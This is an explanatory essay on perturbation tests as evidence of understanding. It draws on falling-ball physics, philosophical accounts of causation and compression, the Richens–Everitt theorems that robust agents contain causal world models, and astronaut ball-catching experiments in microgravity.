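# Testing understanding by changing the task, from microgravity to altered rules

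## What is a perturbation test, and what is it meant to tell apart?

A perturbation test changes a familiar task, or the environment around it, in a known way and measures how performance changes. The familiar version is the default task, and the changed version is the altered task. Teachers do this informally when they set an exam question that no past paper contains. Researchers do it more systematically with people, robots and AI systems, because a good score on familiar cases doesn't show how the test-taker produces its answers.

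A test-taker's answers might come from a lookup table, which stores pairs of inputs and responses with no rule connecting them. They might come from a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives right answers in familiar conditions without representing why they are right. Or they might come from a compact causal model, which is a short description of how the variables in a situation affect one another. The test-taker can use such a model to work out the effects of many changes, including ones nobody has tried yet. Most real test-takers probably mix these. The mixture matters when conditions change, because a causal model may still be very useful in cases where memorised answers are useless.

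### What a familiar score leaves open

Suppose three systems predict how long a dropped ball takes to land. The first is a table of measured times: 0.32 seconds from half a metre, 0.45 from one metre and 0.64 from two. The second is a rule fitted to those measurements, t = 0.452√h, with t in seconds and h in metres. The third is the law of free fall, t = √(2h/g), where g is gravitational acceleration, about 9.81 m/s² at Earth's surface. All three do equally well on the heights in the table, and more questions about those heights would not distinguish them.

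The weaker candidate for understanding can even score higher. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, imagine a similar pair of systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a set of real observations and gets 83% of an assessment right. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws and gets 76%, because its formula leaves out the air friction that affected the observations. The fictional Dr Benchmark, who thinks performance at least partly constitutes understanding, prefers LOOK-UP, while Dr Decode, who treats performance as indirect evidence about what is inside, prefers EQUATION. Chen and colleagues rightly say that the verdict depends on one's account of understanding, but they also point to a test that helps whichever doctor is right, which is to ask about a time that LOOK-UP has no entry for and only EQUATION can answer.

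In 2012 the computer scientists Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd schema challenge, which uses pairs of sentences that differ by one word. If someone pours water from a bottle into a cup until "it" is full, "it" is the cup, but if "full" is changed to "empty", "it" is the bottle. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* reports that the winning program in a 2016 competition got 58% of the sentences right, barely better than guessing, and that five years later language models reached about 97% on one set. But many of the sentences could be solved by a shortcut. If a sports car passes a mail truck because "it" was going faster, a program can pick the right vehicle by associating sports cars with speed, without understanding overtaking. Researchers then tested models on twin sentences from a larger collection and gave credit only when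 both answers were right, and the models of the day scored well below people. Those models are long out of date, but the scoring method is still good, because an association that ignores the changed word gives the same answer for both twins and so gets one wrong.

### Dropping the ball somewhere else

For a drop from eight metres, the table has no entry, while the fitted rule and the law both give 1.28 seconds. But the choice of height matters. At 1.5 metres, a straight line between the stored times for one and two metres gives 0.545 seconds, and the true figure is 0.553, so a table with interpolation would pass. Extending the same line to eight metres gives 1.78 seconds, which is half a second too long. Both heights are new, but only eight metres lies outside the range of the data. Researchers call a case out-of-distribution when it is unlike the cases a system trained on, and this example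 shows why they have to specify how it differs.

On the Moon, where g is 1.62 m/s², the ball takes 1.11 seconds to fall one metre, but the fitted rule still gives 0.45. The rule is correct for Earth. Its constant, 0.452, is √(2/9.81) to three figures, so it includes Earth's gravity, but it looks like a fixed fact about falling. Someone who has only the rule has no separate term for gravity to adjust.

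Astronauts in orbit float because they are falling, not because they have left gravity behind. At 400 kilometres up, roughly the height of the International Space Station, Newton's inverse-square law still gives about 8.7 m/s², nearly nine tenths of the value on the ground. NASA explains orbit with a cannon on a very tall mountain. If the ball is fired fast enough, it falls around the Earth continuously. The station and everything in it travel together at about 28,000 kilometres per hour, so an object that an astronaut lets go of stays beside the astronaut. The object would register zero on a scale, but its mass has not changed. The European Space Agency's page *Microgravity and ISS2* distinguishes perfect weightlessness from microgravity, in which small residual forces such as air drag and solar pressure remain. Researchers commonly write 0g for this near-weightlessness of free fall and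 1g for the normal condition on Earth's surface.

In orbit, then, the correct answer is that the ball does not land. (A steady residual push of a millionth of g towards the floor would bring it down from one metre in about seven and a half minutes.) Even someone who knows the law can get this wrong by putting the true local gravity of 8.7 m/s² into the formula, which gives 0.48 seconds. The g in the formula has to be the ball's acceleration relative to the floor. On the ground this equals gravitational acceleration, because the floor stays put. In orbit the floor falls too, so the relative acceleration is practically zero, and the predicted time grows without limit as that acceleration approaches zero. A causal model therefore has to include what the symbols stand for and which physical arrangement the equation describes, as well as the equation itself.

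| Situation | Correct answer | Table of times | Fitted rule | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, 1 m | 0.45 s | 0.45 s | 0.45 s | 0.45 s |
| Earth, 8 m | 1.28 s | no entry | 1.28 s | 1.28 s |
| Moon, 1 m | 1.11 s | 0.45 s | 0.45 s | 1.11 s |
| Orbit, 1 m | does not land | 0.45 s | 0.45 s | does not land, if g is relative to the floor |

Each change in this table tests something different, so a system that passes one row may fail the next. The Earth and Moon rows also show that being compact and being causal are separate properties. The fitted rule is about as compact as a rule can be, but it cannot represent the effect of gravity. Suppose a system instead stored the measured time for each of a thousand heights under each of a thousand strengths of gravity. Those million entries would give the right lunar answer and the right effect of changing either variable, so they would contain causal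 information without being compact. A tester who wants to credit a system with a compact causal model therefore needs separate evidence for each property.

### What to change, and what to tell the test-taker

Some changes to a problem about a falling ball are superficial, such as painting the ball red, calling it a sphere, or dropping it in a gymnasium. The right answer stays the same, so a system that changes its answer has been relying on something irrelevant. Changing the ball's mass is a more interesting test because mass is a physical quantity and many people expect it to matter, yet without air, a heavy ball and a light one dropped from the same height take equally long to land.

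Other changes replace a convention. If an experimenter announces that times should be given in beats of half a second, the fall from one metre lasts 0.90 beats. The fall is the same, but its duration is written in a different unit. A well-known example is addition in base 9, where 5 plus 6 is written 12, meaning one nine and two ones. Researchers call a task counterfactual when it replaces a usual convention or fact with a stated alternative. "Suppose gravity were 1.62 m/s²" is also a counterfactual task for someone on Earth, but it changes a physical parameter, so the answer requires working out a different course of events.

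A perturbation test can also change the question instead of the physical conditions. The fitted rule can be rearranged to find the height from which a ball takes exactly one second to fall (4.9 metres). If the question is how strong gravity is when a ball takes one second to fall one metre, the law gives 2 m/s², but the fitted rule can't give an answer because gravity is not among its variables.

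Ideally the change is an intervention, which means that the experimenter changes one variable or mechanism from outside and leaves the rest of the system alone. Real changes rarely isolate one variable like this. A trip to the Moon changes gravity but also removes the air, which affects a feather's fall much more than a steel ball's. A person in orbit has to cope with a floating body as well as floating objects, using an internal model of gravity that formed in 1g. This model is the nervous system's built-in expectation of how gravity moves objects and loads the body.

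The same lunar drop tests something different depending on whether the tester announces the change, leaves the system to discover it, or retrains the system under the new conditions. If the tester announces that g is 1.62 m/s², the law needs no lunar data. If not, a single observed drop (one metre, 1.11 seconds) is enough to work out g, and from that the time for two metres, 1.57 seconds. But a single drop is also enough to repair the fitted rule, because replacing 0.452 with 1.11 makes it work everywhere on the Moon. Even the table works again if someone remeasures every height. So success after retraining is little evidence of whether a system had a causal model beforehand. The systems still differ in how much new data they need, which the final score alone doesn't show.

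Even when the tester announces the change, the test-taker may not understand it. The tester can check this with a simple control question, called a comprehension check, such as whether a ball falls faster or more slowly on the Moon than on Earth. A test-taker that answers "faster" has not grasped the altered condition, so its wrong time for the one-metre drop is poor evidence about anything else.

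### The accounts of understanding behind the method

The most direct reason to count surviving a change as a sign of understanding comes from the philosopher James Woodward, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) sets out. In this theory, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. The intervention has to act on E only through C. A causal explanation is valuable because it answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". An explanation of the electric field around a charged wire, for instance, should also let us work out what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop. The colour of the wire does not belong in the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. A perturbation test puts questions of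 this sort to a system and checks the answers. A theorem also links coping with a broad enough range of interventions to having a causal model.

In Woodward's theory, a causal generalisation can hold under some interventions and fail under others, and the range over which it holds is its invariance. Hooke's law describes a spring until someone stretches it too far. The inverse-square law of gravity holds far more widely, but it too fails where the effects of general relativity become important. The story about the ball was therefore too simple. The fitted rule is a causal generalisation, since it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the height, but its invariance does not extend to changes in gravity. The free-fall law also has limits, since it fails for a feather falling through air. The question "Does this system have a causal model?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies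 which variables, and over what range.

Several philosophers locate understanding in this readiness for change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a mechanic who understands engines and can therefore make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will or won't affect the others. Stephen Grimm describes what such a person has in mind as a "mobile" map, in which changing one value shifts the others. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a special mental power. Kareem Khalifa holds that the abilities involved are "especially unspecial", the ordinary ones that scientists use to test hypotheses. This dispute is more about psychology than method, so a tester probably doesn't need to settle it.

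A second tradition ties understanding to compression. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld argues that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and more minimal representation. Wilkenfeld gives the example of a graduate student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. Forgetting one step, even a trivial one, is a small perturbation that would distinguish this student from an experienced logician. The student could not have produced the rest of the proof, while the logician could rebuild it from a few remembered essentials.

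But shorter is not always deeper. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, compare Johannes Kepler, who condensed Tycho Brahe's planetary records into three laws, with an imaginary stenographer who rewrites the same records in shorthand. Both compress, and only Kepler learns anything about the planets. They conclude that compression is the "shadow" of understanding: a mental model of how a domain hangs together makes the data predictable, and one need not store what one can predict. In symbols, a model M compresses data D when

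L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D),

where L is the length of a description in bits, L(M) is the cost of stating the model, and L(D|M) is the cost of whatever the model leaves unpredicted.

The example of the ball shows that compression alone does not always favour the law over a fitted rule. On data from Earth, both leave the same errors and the fitted rule takes no more space to write down, so the inequality does not favour the law. Adding only lunar data does not change this, because a new constant for the Moon is about as long to write down as a new value of g. The law starts to give a shorter description when the same g also fixes the swing of a pendulum and the arc of a thrown stone, since one number then replaces several constants. Compression therefore favours causal structure only if the data are varied enough to contain evidence of it, and there may have been no pressure on a system trained on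 a narrow set of cases to learn that structure.

Queloz and Beckmann also explain why it helps to test altered cases instead of watching a system for longer. Two agents can have the same track record but differ in how they would handle something new, and a counterfactual question can quickly reveal that difference. Queloz and Beckmann caution that robust competence has several possible sources. Achilles was robustly good at fighting, largely because of his strength and reflexes. Similarly, a robot with a very stiff arm might withstand a disturbance that it does not represent in any way.

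### Four tests, and tennis in orbit

*Evaluating Understanding* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2017) gives the account closest to the practice of testing machines. Bieger and Thórisson hold that understanding a phenomenon means building and using a causal-relational model of it, which captures the causal and other relevant relations among its parts and between those parts and the rest of the world. They propose four kinds of test, with a small electronic adding circuit as their running example.

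In a prediction test, the test-taker gets the values of some variables at some times and has to work out others. The questions can go from cause to effect or from effect to cause, as in "it took 0.64 seconds, so how high was it?". Bieger and Thórisson note that a wrong answer to the second kind might come from weak reasoning towards causes rather than a faulty model.

In a goal-achievement test, the system has to produce a specified outcome, usually by planning backwards from it. For example, to make a ball land exactly one second after release, the system should drop it from 4.9 metres on Earth and from 0.81 metres on the Moon.

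To explain an outcome, the system must pick out the causes that matter, so a printout of everything it has stored would not count as an explanation. For example, an AND gate gives an output only when both of its inputs are on. If one input was on all along and the other has just switched on, a good explanation of the new output cites the second.

Re-creation means producing the phenomenon again, often from other materials. In the circuit example, the system must make an OR gate out of an AND gate and three NOT gates. In the ball example, one could ask for a way to reproduce a lunar fall on Earth. A glider on a nearly frictionless track tilted by 9.5 degrees accelerates at 1.62 m/s² and covers its first metre in 1.11 seconds. Someone who proposes that track clearly understands what distinguishes a fall on the Moon from one on Earth.

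Bieger and Thórisson consider testing prediction alone the least thorough evaluation. They think a system without understanding might pass some of the four tests but would be unlikely to pass them all. They support this with argument rather than experiment, but the argument is reasonable, because a trick that works for prediction often won't help with design.

Bieger and Thórisson use novel changes to a task to find the boundaries of a model, where it fails and memorised statements take over. They give the example of asking a tennis player, "how would you play tennis in micro-gravity?" A sensible answer would mention that a serve no longer dips into the service box, that a lob never comes down, and that hitting the ball sends the player drifting backwards, because the ball still has mass. They consider the question virtually impossible for anyone who does not understand both tennis and microgravity.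 This is also its weakness as a test, because a hopeless answer does not reveal which of the two the person fails to understand, and one would have to ask about each separately.

### Is a model of the world enough?

Chen and colleagues distinguish ability-based accounts, on which understanding consists in the right pattern of performance, from model-based accounts, on which performance is only evidence of the right internal structure. People who hold a model-based account therefore have reason to examine a network's internals as well as its performance. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple readout that researchers train on the network's frozen internal activity to see whether that activity encodes some quantity, such as the strength of gravity. Chen and colleagues warn that such methods can be unreliable, and that the network might encode information that does not guide its behaviour.

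In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue that someone could have a world model and still not understand. By a world model they mean an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a computer made of spring-loaded dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. A perfect simulation would show that its neighbours never fell, and neither did theirs. The more illuminating explanation is that 641 is prime, and primality is not a state of any domino. They also argue that a person can verify every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order, and can picture electrons jumping between the orbits of Niels Bohr's atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light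 only at certain sharp frequencies.

The obvious response is to let the model contain richer states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this and argue that if states can hold anything, no failure could count against the theory. One reviewer of their paper thought its own argument was circular, because it defines world models too narrowly for them to succeed here.

Perturbation tests supply a better version of the response. Rich states make a theory unfalsifiable only if its defenders may add them after the results are in. Suppose someone claims, before any test, that a system represents primality. The system should then be able to predict where the signal goes for 642, an even number, without simulating any dominoes, and do the same for a machine made of water pipes that runs the same procedure. If it cannot, the claim is false. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*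 (2026) gives prediction a similar role for models of the physical world, where understanding comes first and counterfactual simulation serves to test and refine it.

A perturbation test works well for the dominoes and fairly well for the proof, where an examiner can change an assumption and ask which steps still hold. It works much less well for Bohr's theory, because a student could predict the light from any altered atom and still not know which problem the theory was meant to solve. The examiner would have to ask for an explanation to find that out.

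## If a system copes with every change, must it contain a causal model?

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved that, for one idealised class of tasks, a system that copes with every change must contain a causal model, in the limited sense that an observer could work out the model from the system's behaviour. Researchers already knew that a causal model is enough for coping with known changes, but not whether an agent needs one. Deep learning systems with no explicit causal reasoning sometimes seem to cope just as well by some other route.

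As Richens and Everitt point out, the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that some optimal controller of a system acts as a fixed function of the system's state. People often cite it as a similar result, showing that any good controller must have a model of the system it controls. But a controller that does the same thing in every state would satisfy the theorem without modelling anything.

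### A guessing game

Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly guessing a hidden variable Y, which is either 0 or 1, and nothing for a wrong guess. Left alone, Y is 1 with probability 0.8. The best guess is 1, which earns 0.8 points on average, while an agent that guesses 0 earns 0.2 and so has a regret of 0.6. Regret is the average reward of the best possible policy minus the average reward of the agent's own policy:

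δ = E[U | π*] − E[U | π],

where U is the reward, π is the agent's rule for choosing and π* is the best rule.

An experimenter now interferes with the game. A local intervention replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f does not depend on any other variable. It could fix the variable at a constant, add two to it, or swap 0 and 1. Richens and Everitt restrict themselves to such changes because other changes could require the experimenter to know the causal structure first. For example, making Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already causes X. A mixture chooses among several local interventions at random, with stated probabilities.

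In this game, the experimenter forces Y to 0 with probability q, leaves it alone otherwise, and tells the agent what q is. Y is then 1 with probability (1 − q) × 0.8. A good agent guesses 1 while this is above one half and 0 once it is below, so it switches when

(1 − q) × 0.8 = 0.5, which gives q = 0.375.

An observer who doesn't know the 0.8 probability can work it out from the agent's answers, even though each answer is only 0 or 1. The observer tries many values of q to find the switching point, 0.375, and then calculates 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

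The same method can reveal causes. Suppose the experimenter sets another variable, X, to 1 and repeats the procedure. If the switch moves to q = 0.444, Y is now 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, so X is a cause of Y. Suppose also that setting X to 0 moves the switch to 0.286, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7. If no hidden factor affects both variables, the observer can now work out the whole model from the three switching points. X must be 1 half the time when left alone, because that is the only way 0.9 and 0.7 can average to 0.8.

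A record of how X and Y vary together would not have been enough, because a world in which Y causes X could produce the same record. In that world, Y is still 1 with probability 0.8, and X is 1 with probability 0.5625 when Y is 1 and 0.25 when Y is 0. Every combination of X and Y occurs exactly as often as before, but setting X has no effect on Y.

| What the experimenter does to X | Best switching point if X causes Y | Best switching point if Y causes X |
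|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Sets it to 1 | 0.444 | 0.375 |
| Sets it to 0 | 0.286 | 0.375 |

An agent that has only watched X and Y can't tell which column to follow. Richens and Everitt conclude from this that a training method can produce systems that adapt to such changes only if its data and built-in assumptions together determine which variable causes which. Passively recorded data usually don't determine this.

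### The three theorems

In the general result, the environment is a causal Bayesian network. This is a diagram G with arrows from causes to effects and no loops, plus a probability P(vᵢ | paᵢ) for each value vᵢ of a variable given the values paᵢ of its direct causes. We write σ for a change, Σ for the set of all mixtures of local interventions, and π_σ for the agent's policy under σ.

Theorem 1 concerns perfect agents. For almost all tasks of the right kind, the optimal policies π*_σ for every σ in Σ determine both G and the joint probabilities P of all the variables upstream of the reward. The proof starts with the variables that affect the reward directly, uses switching points to find their probabilities, and then works back through their causes. The result covers variables that the agent cannot observe, but not variables that have no bearing on the reward. In the world where Y causes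 X, for example, one cannot infer how Y affects X from an agent that never sees X.

"Almost all" here means that the exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible probabilities and rewards, so drawing those numbers from a smooth distribution would have zero probability of producing an exception. Richens and Everitt give an example of an exception in which X changes how widely Y varies but not its average, while the expected reward depends only on the average. The best choice then never depends on X, so no choice can reveal X's influence on Y.

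Theorem 2 allows for mistakes. If the agent's regret is at most δ under every change in Σ, its policies determine an approximate model P′ with

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the guessing game, an agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.344 and q = 0.406, so the observer's estimate of the 0.8 could be anything from 0.76 to 0.84. With a regret of up to 0.01, the estimate lies between 0.79 and 0.81.

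As regret grows, weak causes are the first that we can no longer be sure an agent takes into account. Consider an agent that ignores X and always switches at 0.375. If the experimenter only sets X and forces Y to 0, this agent never loses more than 0.125 points on average. So an observer who knows only that its regret under these changes is below 0.15 can't conclude that it takes any account of X. An agent that tosses a coin never has a regret above 0.5 in this game, so a guarantee that regret is below 0.5 doesn't show that an agent knows anything.

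Theorem 3 proves the converse, that someone with the true causal model can find the best policy under any of these changes. If the model's probabilities are off by at most ε, the regret grows in proportion to ε. The model also works for other rewards. If a correct guess of 0 now earns five points, the agent should guess 1 only if the probability that Y is 1 is above 0.833. It should therefore guess 0 when X is left alone and 1 when someone sets X to 1, and both answers follow from the recovered model without new data.

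Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. They allowed regret of up to 30% of the difference in expected reward between the two available decisions, and still identified the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They simulated the agents instead of training them, by computing the best decision and having the agent choose at random whenever the worse one was within the bound. This is good evidence that the procedure tolerates error, but it doesn't show how often real systems meet the premise.

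### How far real tests are from the premise

The theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's choice does not affect the variables that determine its reward, such as predicting where a ball will land, but not hitting it. Richens and Everitt thought this assumption mostly simplified the proofs, whereas Dalcy considered it a major restriction in an Alignment Forum review, *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*. Richens and Everitt were right that the result would extend. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a version for agents that act on their surroundings, such as a factory robot that moves about and transforms products.

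A second assumption is that at least one change alters the best choice. If none did, an agent could pass every test with one fixed answer. So passing a test with a superficial change, such as a repainted ball, can't show that a system has a causal model.

The theorem also requires the agent to know which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt defend this by arguing that known changes are easier to handle than unknown ones, so any knowledge an agent needs when it knows the change is also needed when it doesn't. That is correct, but an agent in the guessing game that got neither an announcement nor any data could not have low regret, since no single guess is right both when q is 0 and when q is 1. Dalcy objects that the theorem gives the agent something like a sense organ outside the world, which reports interventions directly, while real agents have to detect changes with senses that are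 part of the world. The theorem therefore fits a test with a clearly announced change much better than an astronaut's first hours in orbit.

The biggest gap is the number of changes. A variable with two values has four local interventions: leaving it alone, swapping its values, fixing it at 0 and fixing it at 1. Ten such variables have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and the theorem requires low regret under all of them and every mixture of them. It also requires low regret when the experimenter hides some of the agent's inputs. Richens and Everitt count this as a local intervention, but Dalcy doubts that it is one, because hiding a variable disturbs only the agent, whereas fixing it at a constant would also disturb everything else it affects. If Dalcy is right, the theorem requires a little more than low regret under local interventions, but the proof is unaffected.

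Passing a handful of tests doesn't show that an agent copes with every change. Suppose a tester tries q = 0.3 and q = 0.45, each with X left alone and with X set to 1. In both conditions the right guess is 1 at q = 0.3 and 0 at q = 0.45, so the agent that ignores X passes all four tests. A fifth test at q = 0.4 with X set to 1 would catch it, because the right guess is 1 and the agent guesses 0. The four passes do show that the agent acts as if the probability of Y is between 0.71 and 0.91. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, but they haven't proved how much. The theorem doesn't cover changes that add a new variable or bias which cases the agent sees.

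### Many goals instead of many environments

A tester can also leave the environment unchanged and vary the agent's goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act over many steps in an environment with finitely many states, fixed rules, and a route from every state to every other. The agent sees the current state and is given goals that are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. It achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. The observer recovers P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

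The proof again relies on a switch. Suppose an action works with probability 0.8, and the agent has to try it 100 times. It may commit either to at most r successes or to more than r, and its first move shows which. When r is small, more than r is the better bet. A perfect agent changes sides at r = 80, the median number of successes, and the observer reads off roughly 0.8. For imperfect agents that don't randomise, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

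√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.06. Raising δ to 0.5 increases it only to 0.08, so even an agent that often fails at long tasks must carry a lot of information about its environment.

The result depends on the length of the goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next step even when nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from its policy. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. The researchers tested trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's premise, but the recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

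Coping with new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. In a room with a barometer whose needle always moves with the air pressure, an agent that never touches the needle could plan perfectly by predicting the two together, without knowing which drives the other. If somebody turned the needle by hand, the agent would need to know that the pressure drives the needle. A system that handles every new request in a familiar setting may therefore fail a perturbation test.

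Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that randomise. These agents must have δ below one half, because an agent that only has to do half as well as possible could toss a coin between any two alternatives, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker for them. With goals of 201 sub-goals, P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.066, compared with 0.042 for agents that do not randomise. Cifuentes also shows that for non-randomising agents with δ below one half, goals offering just two alternative sequences are enough, which makes the premise much less demanding.

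Cifuentes's extension to partial observation is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and set no deadline. After its first move, the agent can act at random and will eventually make all the required attempts, so it only has to know which outcome is likelier. It can even achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and might fail if time mattered. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead assume that the environment periodically resets. They recover a model of what the agent will observe, which is a more natural thing to expect an agent with limited senses to know.

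### Does the agent store the model it reveals?

These proofs rely only on the agent's behavior. In the guessing game, a table could list the right guess for each q from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, under each of the three treatments of X. From its 303 entries, one could work out that the probability of Y is between 0.79 and 0.81 and that X causes Y, although no entry contains a causal claim or a probability. Richens and Everitt correctly describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to a causal model.

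Dalcy thinks the term "world model" is misleading because it suggests a distinct part of the agent that the other parts use. Dalcy compares the theorem with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result about choices between gambles. If someone's choices are consistent in certain ways, an observer can construct a utility function that fits them, but this doesn't show that the person has such a function in mind and maximises it. Richens and colleagues accept the point about structure and say their theorem does not show that an agent uses its model for planning.

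The theorems are stronger than this comparison suggests in one respect, though. Richens and colleagues note that the older kind of result can attach beliefs to an agent that acts at random, and those beliefs need not match anything in the world. In their theorems, the probabilities recovered from the agent's behaviour must be close to the true ones, because an agent with badly wrong probabilities would have high regret.

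The proof also doesn't show that any learning took place, although the 2024 title uses the word "learn". A programmer who knew all the probabilities could have written the guesses in by hand, and the observer would recover the same model. A compact causal model is probably the only practical way to handle millions of possible changes, but this depends on limits to memory and training data, which the theorems leave out.

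## How do people trained by Earth's gravity perform in weightlessness?

The theorems of Richens and colleagues show how to recover a model from agents that make few mistakes, whereas researchers studying people in weightlessness infer a model from their mistakes. Astronauts arrive in orbit after decades of practice in 1g. If all their errors are in the direction that Earth's gravity would explain, they are probably still relying on their internal model of gravity.

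### Catching a ball that doesn't speed up

In 1998, French and Italian researchers tested how astronauts catch a ball on Neurolab, a space shuttle mission devoted to the nervous system. A spring-loaded device launched the ball from the cabin's ceiling towards the astronaut's hand, and the researchers recorded how the muscles contracted in anticipation, as Bunk describes in *Global Cooperation Enhances Space Flight Research*. In free fall, the ball kept its starting speed of 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second.

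The astronauts always caught the ball, which *Gravity as a Strong Prior* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2017) attributes to the design of the task. Counting catches alone would have shown no effect of weightlessness, but the astronauts began their movements earlier, relative to the ball's arrival, than they did on the ground. They did so on the third, ninth and fifteenth days of the flight. After starting too early, they rotated the forearm and then turned it back, perhaps because they could see that the ball was late, before catching it.

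Suppose the ball has 1.5 metres to travel. In orbit it takes d/v seconds, where d is the distance and v the speed. If it accelerated as on Earth, it would take

t = (√(v² + 2gd) − v) / g.

| Speed of the ball | Arrival in orbit | Arrival with Earth's gravity | Predicted early start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 2.14 s | 0.49 s | 0.28 s |
| 1.7 m/s | 0.88 s | 0.41 s | 0.12 s |
| 2.7 m/s | 0.56 s | 0.34 s | 0.07 s |

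The predicted early start is much smaller than the gap between the two arrival times because the catcher watches the ball all the way down and keeps updating the prediction. Some prediction is unavoidable, though. Lacquaniti, Bosco and colleagues (2013), in *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans*, put the delay between seeing something and moving in response at about 150 to 200 milliseconds, so a catcher who acted on the latest image would reach for a place the ball had already left. Let λ be the lead time, meaning how long before the expected contact the catcher starts to move. A catcher who expects gravity starts when the remaining distance is vλ + ½gλ². In orbit the ball needs λ + gλ²/2v seconds to cover that distance, so the catcher is early by

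gλ² / 2v.

The last column of the table uses a λ of 0.2 seconds.

A catcher who expected no acceleration would divide the remaining distance by the current speed. That catcher would be perfectly timed in orbit but about 0.06 seconds late on Earth for a ball dropped from half a metre. Real people instead tense their muscles at roughly the right moment on Earth, whatever height the ball falls from, and too early in orbit. Lacquaniti and colleagues point out that the errors in orbit would be odd if people had no expectation of gravity, because people see constant speeds well and use them successfully to intercept things that move horizontally. The astronauts could therefore have timed these catches from sight alone. Their errors are evidence for a model of gravity because they were all in the direction that an expectation of 1g predicts, whereas errors in both directions would have suggested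 confusion.

Scientific American's *Can't Get g Out of My Head* reports that the astronauts reached for the ball too soon even though they knew they were weightless. They would have passed a comprehension check about how a ball moves in the cabin, but that knowledge did not correct their movements.

Catchers might start early because they represent gravity as a quantity, or because they have learned a cruder rule, such as "start sooner for things that come from above". If they represent gravity, the formula above predicts an error four times as large for the slowest ball as for the fastest, whereas a fixed head start would not vary with speed. A later laboratory study, *Interception of vertically approaching objects*, found that people's timing for constant-speed targets varied systematically with the targets' speed, in a way that a purely optical account doesn't easily explain. But nobody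 had repeated the catching experiment in space when Jörges and López-Moliner reviewed it almost twenty years after the flight, so the orbital evidence comes from a single mission.

Evidence from the brain makes the crude rule less likely. When researchers used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in the temporo-parietal junction, a region on the side of the brain that also handles signals about balance, volunteers became worse at intercepting targets that moved under normal gravity but not under reversed gravity. Patients with damage to nearby areas showed a similar pattern. The disruption selectively removed the advantage that people normally have with falling objects. This is some evidence that people use a model of gravity, which the theorems about agents could not show because they established only that a model can be extracted from an agent's behaviour.

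### What practice changes

If the internal model contains a value for gravity, practice might change that value. Myrka Zago and Francesco Lacquaniti tested this on Earth. A ball dropped behind a screen while a projection on the screen showed its supposed position. Volunteers had to punch the ball as it reached the screen's lower edge. Some projected balls accelerated at 1g and others descended at constant speed, as they would in 0g. The share of constant-speed balls was 0, 9, 50, 91 or 100 per cent, depending on the group, and most groups returned for a second day with the proportions reversed.

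Volunteers improved quickly at the constant-speed balls but stopped improving after five or six trials, when they were still worse than with 1g balls. If practice had lowered the value of gravity in the model, they should have started punching too late at the 1g balls, which really accelerated. They didn't, whatever mixture they had trained on. They also didn't seem to acquire a separate model for 0g, because that should eventually have made their timing correct, and their timing levelled off before it got there.

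A third explanation fits better. The volunteers may have kept the 1g model but relied on it for a shorter time, by waiting longer before they committed themselves. In the formula above, this reduces λ and leaves g unchanged. In the group that saw equal numbers of both kinds, timing levelled off at 123 milliseconds. With that lead time, the predicted error for a ball at 0.7 metres per second falls from 0.28 seconds to 0.11. Lacquaniti and colleagues estimate that the delay between seeing and moving rarely drops below about 110 milliseconds, so the error can't fall much further. A person can therefore get much better at an altered task without revising the faulty expectation.

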